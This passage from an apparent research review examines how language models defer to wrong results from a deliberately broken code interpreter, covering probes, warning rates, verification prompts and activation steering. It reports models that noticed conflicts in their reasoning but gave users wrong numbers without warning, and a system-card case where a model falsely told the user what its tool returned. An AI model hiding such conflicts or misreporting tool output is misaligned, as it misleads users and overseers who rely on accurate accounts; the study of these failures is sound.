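A value of 0.5 means the probe does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the groups perfectly. The results were 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B.

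The probe shows only that the activations differ between the two groups. They could differ for reasons that have little to do with knowing about an error, so the result doesn't establish that the models knew the number was wrong and reported it anyway.

Some of the differences are visible in the text. All the modulo, logarithm and power problems have positive answers, so a negative output on one of these is always corrupted. The number of decimals could also reveal the corruption. For example, if the model's code rounds its result to three places, a working interpreter might print 7.047, but multiplying that by 1.25 gives 8.80875. Unless the software trims the extra digits, a probe could learn to detect long decimals.

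The two groups also contain different mixes of problems. Gemma-4-31B accepted the correct result on all 300 problems, including 100 addition and modulo problems, but it never copied a wrong sum or remainder in the small-error condition. A probe could therefore score well on those 100 problems just by recognising the operation. The researchers kept all runs of a given problem together when they split the data for training and testing, so the probe couldn't rely on memorising individual problems, but it could still learn to recognise types of problem. The different mixes can't explain a perfect score by themselves, because logarithms and powers appear in both groups, but they make the probe's task easier.

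In their search experiments, Zhang and colleagues used surface features of a run's first step to predict whether the run would fail. These features included the lengths of the texts and the overlap in wording between the question and the returned page. The predictions scored 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B on the same 0.5-to-1 scale, even though such features reveal very little about what either model had noticed.

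Even if the probe detects a mismatch between the tool's number and the model's own estimate, the model may not use that information when it answers. Pushing the activations in a similar direction generally made models copy the tool's number less often, so the information can probably affect the answer, but this doesn't show that it normally does.

### Probes for a model's own mistakes

An earlier study, *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), went further in testing what its probes detected. It gave the small model Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and examined its activations just before it answered. The model used no tool, so any error was its own.

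One set of probes predicted the first digit of the answer the model was about to give, and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer. Both were right more than 90% of the time, even though the data included as many wrong answers as right ones. The researchers could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model was about to make a mistake, either by checking whether the two predicted digits matched or by training a probe to predict errors directly. Probes trained on these sums were also about 85% accurate on steps from simple word problems, without further training.

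These probes could have been adding the two numbers themselves, since both are stored in the activations. To test this, the researchers looked at the fifth of 26 layers. Probes could already read the digits of both numbers there with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they couldn't reliably predict the sum until much later layers. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have been able to predict the sum as soon as they could read both numbers. The researchers cautiously conclude that the later layers hold partial and noisy information about the correct answer, which the probes clean up.

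This makes it plausible that models also carry some information about the right answer when a calculator gives them a wrong one, but it doesn't show that the probes in the broken-interpreter experiment used that information. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because the GPT-OSS-20B probe used layer 7, in the first third of the network, while in Gemma 2 2B the correct sum became readable only in the later layers. A probe that works so early may be responding to the form of the output. This comparison is only weak evidence, since the models and problems differ.

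A stricter test would use only plausible errors with the right sign and a normal number of decimals, and would match the problems in the two groups. It could also compare problems that the model can and can't solve unaided. If the signal comes from the model's own estimate, it should be stronger on the problems the model can solve, while a signal from odd formatting should be about the same on both.

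The same study also shows that a model can fail to correct most errors even after a probe detects them. Among 685 steps from word problems, the probe flagged 178 real errors and raised 22 false alarms. The researchers then told the model that the flagged step looked suspicious and had it try again. Their best wording fixed 21 of the 178 real errors (11.8%). Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit in their search experiments, where rejecting bad evidence helped only if the model's own answer was reliable. The models in the main interpreter experiment are much better at arithmetic, so they should usually have a better answer of their own to fall back on.

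### What the user hears

A model that can't decide between two numbers can still mention that they disagree, but models in the interpreter experiment almost never did. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna check the final answers for explicit warnings about the tool's reliability. It found warnings in 119 of 7,520 copied answers (1.6%), with small and large errors combined.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 74 of these warnings, and its rate of 9.6% was the highest of the 14 models. Gemma-4-12B and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B each warned in 6.5% of their copied answers. The other 11 models warned in 2.1% or less, and six of them never warned, including GPT-5.4-nano, with 1,036 copied answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, with 993.

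The thinking version of Qwen3-30B is the clearest example of a model whose reasoning mentions a problem that its final answer leaves out. It copied the wrong answer in 355 small-error runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of them, but none of the 355 final answers contained a warning. A user who sees only the final answer gets a wrong number to three decimal places and no reason to doubt it. An automatic check of the reasoning might catch many of these errors, provided it didn't also flag too many correct results.

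The prompt may have slightly discouraged warnings, because it asks for a number on a final line and doesn't invite comments, and people rarely expect a discussion when they ask for a logarithm. But the models could still write above that line, and a one-sentence warning would have been enough.

Models can give such warnings. Muse-Glimmer-30B warned the user in 53.3% of the wrong answers it copied from web searches. With the interpreter, it gave no warnings in the 37 copied answers that the researchers could assess, compared with the roughly 20 expected at its search rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash warned in about 10% of copied answers with either tool. Different judge models assessed the two tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as Muse's.

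### A right answer with a false report

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes makes the opposite mistake, giving the correct answer but misreporting what the tool returned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a test in which a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic found that when tools gave inaccurate or surprising results, the model sometimes misreported them in this way, typically stating the result it expected.

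This would count as a success by the measures in the broken-calculator studies, because the final number is correct. But the user gets a false account of what happened and has no way to learn that the tool is broken. If the model's expectation were wrong and the tool right, the same habit would hide a correct result.

Anthropic traced which internal features had produced the number 491. The model had already worked out this answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, one internal pathway pushed the output towards the tool's 492 and another pushed it towards the earlier 491. The second had the stronger effect. Anthropic concludes that the model didn't insert the number in order to deceive.

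What happened after the model wrote 491 is harder to interpret. Features associated with deception and mistakes became active, and Anthropic used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, which described the response as deceptive. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model recognised the mismatch after the fact. If so, the model didn't mention the mismatch even after recognising it. The analysis covers a single episode, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

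The same document includes a case with no tool, in which a model's final answer contradicted its own working. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but kept writing 48, and finally gave 48 as its answer. Training had rewarded 48 because the answer key was wrong, and Anthropic's analysis suggests that the model had memorised that answer. Anthropic didn't see this kind of conflict in ordinary pilot use. The cause is different with a broken calculator, but in both cases a model can write down the right answer and still report a wrong one from another source.

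## Why do models defer to the calculator, and is it unreasonable?

Models are far more likely to copy a wrong number when their own tool returns it than when it appears in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues compared real and pasted output, six models copied the corrupted numbers in 40.2% of runs where the interpreter returned them, 1.8% where the user stated them, and 3.8% where they appeared under the heading "Context".

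The researchers made the same comparison with corrupted web searches and with corrupted summaries from a sub-agent. There, the source made little difference.

| Wrong information | Returned by the tool | Stated by the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Web search | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent's summary | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |

Outside arithmetic, the only clear change went the other way. Models adopted wrong search results about 7 percentage points more often when the user supplied them ("Context") than when their own searches returned them. Gemma-4-31B adopted 66.0% of the wrong answers from its own searches and 83.7% of those the user supplied, but GPT-OSS-20B moved in the opposite direction, from 81.4% to 74.5%. So the models don't have a general preference for tools over users.

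In arithmetic, all six models copied wrong numbers less often from the user than from the interpreter. GPT-5.4-nano copied 60.4% of the interpreter's wrong numbers and 1.0% of the user's, while GPT-5.4-mini copied 48.8% and none. Even Qwen3-30B, which gets about a third of these problems wrong by itself, copied only 6.3% of the user's wrong numbers.

The models evidently used the correct numbers the user gave them while rejecting nearly all the wrong ones, perhaps because it is easier to confirm a right answer than to find one. When the user stated the correct number, the models got about 97% of the answers right. This was 3 points lower than with a working interpreter, but well above the average of about 86% for the same six models alone.

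### What changes along with the source

One explanation is that models trust a Python interpreter more than a user's arithmetic. This would be sensible, since people often get sums wrong and Python almost never does. But the experiment doesn't test this cleanly, because the user's message gives the number without mentioning Python. In the other versions, the user does say where the information came from, writing "Here's what I found online:" in the search version and "I had someone look into these" in the sub-agent version. Models might have copied the number more often if the user had written "Python gives 19,650".

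The instructions could also explain the gap. A model that repeats the interpreter's number may just be following the instruction to use the tool. The search prompt has no such instruction, and the gap doesn't appear with search. This is consistent with that explanation, but a comparison of only two tasks can't establish much.

Yang and colleagues say that the search versions without a tool used the no-tool prompt, but they don't say which prompt the other arithmetic versions used. If it was also the no-tool prompt, the model read "Solve the problem yourself" just before the user offered an answer. That is close to telling the model to disregard the user's answer, and could by itself account for much of the drop.

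Still, the instruction to use the tool probably encourages a model to accept a result unless something looks wrong. Models don't treat it as an order to repeat whatever the tool returns. With the same prompt, adoption was about a quarter as high when the software flipped the sign, and Gemini-3.7-flash copied far fewer wrong numbers than GPT-5.4-nano.

A third possibility is that having a tool changes how the model works. With the interpreter, the model can hand over the calculation before attempting it, and then only has to round and report the output. When the number is already in the prompt and there is no tool, the model would naturally work out the answer itself, and could then compare the two. This would explain why search is different, since a model can't work out who won an election, and taking away the search tool doesn't prompt it to produce a better answer.

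This can't fully explain every model's behavior, because the thinking version of Qwen3-30B often had the correct value in its reasoning when it copied the wrong one. It wasn't among the six models in this comparison, though, and those six may behave differently.

All three explanations predict the gap in arithmetic, and the design changes the source, possibly the instructions, and the interaction together, so it can't separate them. Some small changes to the experiment would help:

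- Keep the interpreter, but say only that it is available. If adoption fell sharply, the instruction would be an important cause.
- Have the user attribute the number to Python. If adoption rose sharply, the model would seem to be responding to the source.
- Insert a finished tool call and its output before the model starts writing. If adoption stayed high, the model wouldn't need to have made the call itself.

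### When deferring is the better bet

Whatever the cause, deferring to a calculator usually helps. With a working interpreter, the six models averaged 99.8%, about 14 points higher than without one. Deferring also saves work, since the model doesn't have to redo every sum. In a broken-calculator experiment, deferring no longer helps, but the model isn't told that the calculator is broken.

A simple calculation shows how strong the case for deferring can be. Suppose GPT-5.4-nano works out 120 × 131 and gets 15,720, but the calculator returns 19,650. For illustration, take the model's no-tool accuracy of 93.6% as the chance that its answer is right, and assume the calculator is right 99.9% of the time, which is an invented figure.

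Let *m* be the chance that the model is right and *c* the chance that the calculator is right. The answers differ, so they can't both be right. If the errors are independent, the probabilities of the two cases that matter are:

- calculator right, model wrong: *c*(1 − *m*) = 0.999 × 0.064 = 0.063936
- model right, calculator wrong: *m*(1 − *c*) = 0.936 × 0.001 = 0.000936

The odds are about 68 to 1 in favour of the calculator. The model and the calculator could both be wrong, but that is even rarer. A model that knew nothing else should therefore report 19,650, even though that answer is wrong in this case.

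The conclusion depends heavily on the calculator's reliability.

| Calculator is right | Calculator right, model wrong | Model right, calculator wrong | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.39% | 0.09% | 68 to 1 for the calculator |
| 99% | 6.34% | 0.94% | 7 to 1 for the calculator |
| 93.6% | 5.99% | 5.99% | even |
| 90% | 5.76% | 9.36% | 1.6 to 1 for the model |

The break-even point is where the two cases are equally likely:

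*c*(1 − *m*) = *m*(1 − *c*)

*c* − *cm* = *m* − *cm*

*c* = *m*

Under these assumptions, the model should choose between its own answer and the calculator's by siding with whichever source is right more often. GPT-5.4-nano should therefore follow any calculator that is right more than 93.6% of the time.

### What the calculation assumes

The example uses the model's average accuracy, but some problems are much easier than others. If a model gets 7 + 8 right 99.95% of the time and the calculator is right 99.9% of the time, the model is about twice as likely to be right when they disagree. So it is reasonable for a model to defer on a logarithm and trust itself on a simple sum. Models do copy far more wrong logarithms than wrong sums, but they also copy wrong answers to problems they can usually solve.

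The calculator's reliability should also include the model's mistakes in using it, because even a perfect calculator gives the wrong answer if the model types the wrong expression. This is rare for single operations. GPT-5.4-nano got 99.7% of answers right with a working interpreter. Using that figure for *c* lowers the odds from 68 to 1 to about 23 to 1.

On broader tasks, the advantage of the tool can be much smaller. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* had models answer each question twice, once using only a tool and once from memory. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions. The tool-based answer was right on 7.2% of all questions, the answer from memory on 2.7%, and neither on 4.2%. When the two conflicted, the tool-based answer was therefore only about 2.7 times as likely to be right. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the answer from memory was right more often,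 on 11.6% of questions against 8.3%. These questions cover facts as well as calculations, and the models are old, so the figures aren't estimates for a calculator. But they show that a tool can be much less reliable when a model uses it than it is by itself.

The figure of 99.9% could also mean two different things. Perhaps one output in a thousand is wrong at random, or perhaps one calculator in a thousand is broken and always gives wrong answers. The distinction doesn't matter much for a single sum, but it matters a lot over a longer session. Suppose a calculator either always works or never does, and the odds start at 999 to 1 that it works. A working calculator gives a different answer from GPT-5.4-nano only when the model is wrong, which is 6.4% of the time, while a broken one does so on practically every problem. Each disagreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.064:

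| Problems, with a disagreement on each | Odds that the calculator works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 to 1 |
| 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 |

After three problems, the model should conclude that the calculator is probably broken. But each run in the main interpreter experiment contained only one problem, so the models could not gather this evidence. A model would also have to do its own calculation each time to notice the disagreements.

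### Where the defence fails

The odds of 68 to 1 assume that the wrong number looks as plausible as the right one, which often isn't true. For example, the product of 120 and 131 can't be negative, so if the calculator returns −19,650, the model can reject it from the sign alone. Its judgement of the sign should be much more reliable than its multiplication.

The same formula applies, with the model's accuracy on the sign replacing its accuracy on the full calculation. If a model judges the sign correctly 9,999 times in 10,000, the odds are about 10 to 1 against a calculator that is right 99.9% of the time. If only half of the calculator's errors affect the sign, the odds are still 5 to 1. These numbers are again invented, but they show why the general reliability of calculators is a poor reason to report an impossible result. GPT-5.4-nano reported such a result in 43.8% of its small-error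 runs with a flipped sign.

Deferring to the calculator can be reasonable even when the correct value appears in the model's reasoning. The model in the first example had found the correct answer but still had good grounds for doubting it.

The better criticism is that the model stopped too soon. A model with an interpreter can look for more evidence, although the example presents the decision as a single choice between two numbers. Once the model has detected a conflict between two answers, one more call, such as a test with 2 + 2, takes little compute and could show which to believe.

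Even a model that chooses the calculator for good reasons should mention the conflict. In the 99.9% example, a disagreement raises the chance that the calculator is wrong from 0.1% to about 1.5%, which is still low but about 15 times as high. The user may also know things the model doesn't, such as whether the tool has failed recently, and the consequences of a wrong answer may be much worse for the user. One sentence about the conflict would let the user decide whether to check, but the models in the interpreter experiment almost never wrote one.

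### Ignoring a tool that is right

Models also make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct results from their tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained to combine written reasoning with Python code. The interpreter worked normally. In one problem, the model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The squared distance is *x*² + (*x*²/2 − 9)², which has a minimum of 17 when *x*² = 16. Python returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and gave that as its answer.

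In tests of four models on four sets of maths problems, at least 15% of each model's wrong answers on each set came after it had ignored a correct result from Python. More broadly, the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's output in 40% to 60% of wrong answers, and the model followed its own reasoning in more than half of those cases. A language model classified the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

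These figures are shares of errors, which makes the problem look more common than it is. If a model gets 85% of problems right and ignores a correct result in 15% of its errors, it does so on only about 2% of all problems. Runs in which the model accepts a correct result mostly end in a right answer, so the sample excludes them. Broken-calculator experiments, by contrast, can detect too much trust but not too little, because the tool is always wrong.

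There are good reasons for models to be more sceptical in this setting. The problems are harder, and a program can run without errors and still answer the wrong question because the model set it up badly. The instructions also differ. The prompt for one family of models, SimpleTIR, calls the result of running code "only auxiliary" and lets the model choose whether to believe it, which is nearly the opposite of "Use the tool to solve the problem".

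Xu and colleagues also tested a rule for deciding when a model should believe the output. Their software scores the model's confidence in the code it has just written:

*C* = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the code, and each *p* is the highest probability the model gave to any token at that position. A very short program with three probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 would score about 0.956. When the score is 0.96 or higher, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that encourages it to believe the result. Otherwise, the added sentence encourages it to reconsider the code or its reasoning.

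The rule raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight models. Accuracy fell when the researchers set the threshold too high or so low that the model always trusted the tool, so trusting the tool only some of the time worked best on these problems.

The rule would probably do harm with a broken calculator, though, because it estimates whether the code is right, not whether the interpreter is working. The code for 120 × 131 is so simple that a model would be almost certain it was right, and the software would then encourage the model to believe the calculator's wrong answer of 19,650.

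*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* reports that conflicts between a tool's output and a model's own answer are most common in mathematics, but it gives the models' preferences only for all subjects combined. When GPT-4o had to choose, it followed a wrong tool over its own correct answer 41.7% of the time, and kept its own wrong answer over a correct tool 41.9% of the time. This suggests no strong preference for either, but the average could easily hide a preference in arithmetic.

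Some tests treat ignoring a tool as a fault. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests 19 models on 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs to look something up, and the tool returns a value chosen to differ from what the model probably remembers. For example, a tool might give a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggest about $180. The model's answer counts as correct if it reports the tool's figure.

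After calling the tool, 17 of the 19 models ignored its result on fewer than 6% of these tasks, and the lowest rate was 0.67%. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-70B at 11.17% and Llama-3.1-8B at 30.43%. The instructions probably help keep the rates low, since the finance prompt calls the tool's output "ground truth" and warns that the model's own knowledge is out of date.

Trusting a tool can therefore be right in one test and wrong in another, because share prices change but the product of two numbers doesn't. A model that always believed its tools would do well on these look-up tasks and badly with a broken calculator. A model can also defer to a tool and still voice doubt. Under the finance prompt, the model must report an unusual value first, but may add that the value seems wrong.

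Models that resist a wrong calculation don't necessarily ignore good tools. Three models took both tests:

| Model | Ignored the look-up result | Copied the wrong calculation, small errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.48% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.30% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.68% | 20.4% |

Gemma-4-31B did best on both. Three models are too few to show a trend, and the differences in the middle column are small, but Gemma's resistance to wrong arithmetic doesn't come from a general distrust of tools.

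## Do warnings and instructions to verify help?

In 2024, a short warning could restore most of the accuracy that some models lost to a broken calculator. The effect looks smaller for current models using a real interpreter. The best instruction tested so far lowered the average rate at which models adopted wrong results from about 40% to 30%, and two of the six models didn't improve.

### Warnings in 2024

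Sun and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt that contained the calculator's output:

- The **disclaimer** tells the model that the tool sometimes gives incorrect answers and asks it to verify the output.
- The **confidence score** is a number from 0 to 1 that appears alongside the disclaimer and indicates how far to trust the result.
- The **checklist** asks whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and all the digits are correct.

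The table shows how often each model gave the right answer despite the broken calculator when the prompt also asked for chain of thought.

| Model (2024) | No warning | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 82% | 76% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 93% | 95% | 95% | 90% |

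GPT-3.5 gained the most and came close to its best score without a tool, 85%. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 had little left to gain.

The disclaimer worked less well when the prompt didn't ask for chain of thought. GPT-3.5's score rose from 23% to 53%, but Command-R's fell from 16% to 14%. Three of the five models had little need for a warning when the prompt included worked examples. With examples and chain of thought, GPT-3.5 scored 87% without a disclaimer and 89% with one. The two Command models still gained. Command-R+'s score rose from 71% to 82% with the disclaimer and 86% with the confidence score, and Command-R's rose from 11% to 23% with the disclaimer, 46% with the checklist and 53% with the confidence score.

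A developer couldn't use that confidence score in practice, because computing it requires already knowing the true answer. Calculators don't produce confidence scores, so the researchers computed one from the edit distance between the calculator's output and the true answer.

The checklist has a similar problem, because the researchers wrote it to match the errors they had injected. It would be much less useful for a scaled result such as 19,650 for 120 × 131, which passes the first three checks. Only the fourth check would reveal the error, and it requires doing the whole multiplication.

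The disclaimer needs no inside knowledge, and in the table it is never more than five points behind the best alternative. But these results may overstate how much it helps. With the disclaimer, Command-R+ scored 84%, above its best no-tool score of 77%, possibly because the wrong numbers still contained useful information. When the calculator flips a sign, for example, every digit is right and the model only has to correct the sign.

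A tool's provider could attach a more realistic reliability rating, perhaps based on records of past failures. Yang and colleagues tested such ratings on corrupted web searches and told six models to take them into account. The models adopted the corrupted results 75.4% of the time without a rating, 74.9% with a "high" rating and 70.3% with a "low" one. Even the low rating made little difference, though it might do more on a calculator, since the model can redo the arithmetic.

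### Three instructions for current models

For the interpreter, Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to their usual prompt:

- **Compare** tells the model to compare the interpreter's result with what it knows, with the constraints of the task and with anything it can derive independently, and to base its answer on that comparison.
- **Verify** applies if the result conflicts with any of these. The model should then make one substantially different check and not just repeat its code.
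- **Disclose** applies if the evidence is inconsistent when the model answers. The model should state the competing values and explain which one it uses.

They tried each instruction once on all 300 problems, both with small errors and with a working interpreter. Every row of the table except the last gives adoption rates.

| Model | Original prompt | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
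| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.4% | 53.3% | 31.3% | 60.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.6% | 40.7% | 40.3% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52.2% | 42.7% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.8% | 23.7% | 41.3% | 46.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20.4% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 4.9% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| **Average** | **40.2%** | **31.2%** | **30.4%** | **38.6%** |
| Average accuracy, working interpreter | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

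The reductions for "compare" and "verify" are too close to rank. The 95% confidence interval is 7.3 to 10.6 points for "compare" and 8.0 to 11.5 points for "verify". The smaller reduction for "disclose" could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons.

The prompts' effects varied widely between models. "Verify" lowered GPT-5.4-nano's rate by 29.1 points but GPT-5.4-mini's by only about 7, while with "compare" the two reductions were almost exactly reversed. It isn't clear why two models from the same family responded so differently, and a developer would have to test each prompt on the model they plan to use. Even if the best of the four prompts were picked for each model after seeing the results, the average rate would be about 27%.

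Muse-Glimmer-30B had little room to improve, but Gemma-4-31B was still copying one wrong number in five. Nearly three quarters of the wrong numbers it copied under the original prompt were logarithms and powers, and all of them had the right sign. These errors are the hardest to see. The "verify" instruction applies only once the model finds a conflict, so it can't help with an error that looks fine. The "compare" instruction applies whether or not the model finds a conflict, but it doesn't require the model to work out its own answer.

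The results by operation fit this explanation, since the instructions mostly helped with errors that models were already fairly good at catching. Across the six models, "verify" reduced the adoption of wrong sums from 21.6% to 8.0%. It reduced the adoption of wrong logarithms only from 66.6% to 58.7%, and of wrong powers from 44.7% to 41.3%. "Compare" did somewhat better on logarithms, reducing adoption to 53.0%.

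The last row of the table matters because a prompt could also lower adoption of wrong results by making a model distrust all results. *MemToC* therefore counts a remedy as successful only if the model still follows correct tools as often as before. All three instructions pass that test on arithmetic. But when web search results were correct, the "compare" instruction lowered average accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9%, and Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. Arithmetic is probably safer because a model that doubts a correct product can recalculate it and get the same number.

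These figures don't show how many answers became correct. Adoption is also a poor measure of whether a model followed the "disclose" instruction, because a model that states both values and then settles on the wrong one has followed it but still counts as adopting the wrong value.

### Why asking again doesn't help

A check is informative only if a working calculator and a broken one would probably give different results. Repeating a calculation doesn't reveal a lasting fault, because a broken calculator returns the same wrong number again. Trying a sum with a known answer is much more informative, since a working calculator never returns 5 for 2 + 2. The model can also do the original calculation itself and compare the answers, though a mismatch may be due to the model's own error.

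The "verify" instruction tells models to change the computation, but running new code is often no better than rerunning the old code, because the broken interpreter scales the new output too. Following the instruction may have made some models more confident in the wrong number.

A reverse calculation would expose the fault. Suppose the interpreter multiplies every result by 1.25 and returns 8.809 for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. If that were right, 2.5 to the power 8.809 would be about 637. It is actually about 3,200, and the broken interpreter would print about 4,000. None of the three instructions includes a reverse calculation or a sum with a known answer, although either would take only one call.

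Zhang and colleagues built repetition into the software in their search experiments. Their filter drew two results for each query and measured the overlap between the words in them:

overlap = words in both results / words in either result

If the overlap was at least 0.5, the model received the result; otherwise it received a message that the search had found nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B, the filter let no corrupted results through, because the corruption varied from one draw to the next. The same filter would accept every error from the pilot's broken calculator, which stores each wrong number, because two queries would return identical results.

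### Making the check compulsory

"Verify" and "disclose" leave the model to decide whether something is wrong. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi compared a compulsory check with two optional ones. In the compulsory version, the software intercepted the model's first answer, told the model to check its reasoning, tool use and result, and had it submit again. In the optional versions, the model could call a verifier. One verifier was a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result. The other used a different mathematical operation, such as substituting a solution back into its equation.

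| Model | No check | Compulsory check | Optional fresh copy | Optional second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 100.0% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.5% | 100.0% | 80.0% | 84.6% |

The table shows accuracy in the corrupted trials. The optional verifiers helped little because the models seldom called them. They called the fresh copy in 7 of 54 trials and the second method in 19 of 55. The final answer was right in 25 of the 26 trials in which they called a verifier, though they may have done so mainly when the error was already obvious.

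The perfect scores probably overstate how much a compulsory check would help if the calculator stayed broken. Only one call per trial was faulty. In 50 of the 55 trials with the compulsory check, the model made at least one more call after the corrupted result, and by then the tool was working again. The problems were also easy enough to solve mentally. The samples are small, and Sonnet's improvement of five problems could be chance (*p* = 0.06).

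The required check had little downside. When the tool worked, each model wrongly flagged a correct result in one of 31 trials, and neither lost any accuracy.

An even stricter design would have the model answer before it sees the calculator's result. Sun and colleagues proposed this in 2024, with a second call in which the model compares the two answers, but left it for later work. Similar designs make people less likely to over-rely on an AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) includes a version for models that use analysis software to look for security flaws. For arithmetic, the design would always give the model a second number to compare, even when the calculator's result looks plausible. But the model would have to do every calculation itself, which is the work the calculator was supposed to save.

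### After the model rejects a number

Rejecting a wrong result only helps if the model has a better one to replace it. The best evidence comes from search experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which the software corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of results. Warning the model in the prompt about unreliable feedback raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points on a 100-point measure of answer overlap. The repetition filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.5 to 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 1.7 to 4.8.

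When searches returned nothing useful, Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama only 2.9, so Llama could answer very few questions after the filter rejected a search. The filter also seems to have rejected a lot of good evidence. At 30% corruption, it accepted only 527 of 1,043 results (51%), although 70% of single results were clean. That acceptance rate is close to the 49% of queries on which two independent draws would both be clean.

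The researchers also divided the questions by whether Qwen could answer them without evidence. At 70% corruption, the filter raised Qwen's success rate by 50.0 points on the 60 questions it could answer, but lowered it by 5.4 points on the other 240. This is partly a result of how the groups were defined, because rejecting a result leaves Qwen to answer without evidence again. When the researchers divided the questions with a separate test, the success rate rose by 27.4 points in the first group and fell by 1.3 points in the second. Zhang and colleagues call this directional evidence, since the results didn't consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

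Arithmetic is a more favourable case. If GPT-5.4-nano rejected every wrong number and solved the problems itself, its expected score would be about 94%. Qwen3-30B's would be about 66%, so the same warning helps it less. When a model can't solve a problem unaided, the most useful response to a suspicious result may be to tell the user that neither the tool's answer nor its own is reliable.

### Steering the model's activations

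Developers can change the model instead of the prompt. Yang and colleagues tried several kinds of further training, but trained and tested those models only on web search. With the interpreter, they tried activation steering, which alters the numbers inside a model while it is writing.

They first ran 200 problems with correct and with corrupted results and recorded the activations just after the first tool output. Averaging the difference between the two conditions gave a direction, roughly the way the activations shift when the result is wrong. On 100 new problems, they then added some of that shift from the first tool output onwards:

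*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *g* × *u*

Here *h* is the original set of activations, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1), *g* is the average gap between the two conditions along *u*, and *α* is the strength, where 1 adds the full gap. This is meant to make the model process every result as if it were corrupted, in the hope that it will examine the results more carefully.

| Model | Strength | Copied the wrong number | Right, broken interpreter | Right, working interpreter |
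|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 58% | 23% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 45% | 29% | 100% |
| | 1 | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 46% | 28% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 42% | 29% | 99% |
| | 1 | 31% | 27% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 28% | 17% | 100% |
| | 0.25 | 25% | 7% | 99% |
| | 1 | 23% | 10% | 24% |

With a small push, Qwen3-30B copied 13 fewer wrong numbers and gave six more right answers, though a gain of six in 100 could easily be chance. With the push at full strength, the model almost stopped copying wrong numbers, but mainly because it could no longer do the task. Even with a working interpreter, it got only 10% of answers right.

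The adoption rate can be misleading by itself. At full strength, GPT-OSS-20B copied 15 fewer wrong numbers, but it gave no more right answers than before, and the runs without a gradable answer rose from 23 to 41.

When the researchers pushed Gemma-4-31B in the opposite direction, at a strength of −0.5, its accuracy with the broken interpreter rose from 17% to 36%, while its adoption rate barely changed. Qwen3-30B responded as expected to a push of −0.25, copying 86% of the wrong numbers. Pushing along this direction evidently doesn't adjust distrust predictably in every model, so a developer would have to find a suitable setting for each one and check that it does no harm when the tool works.
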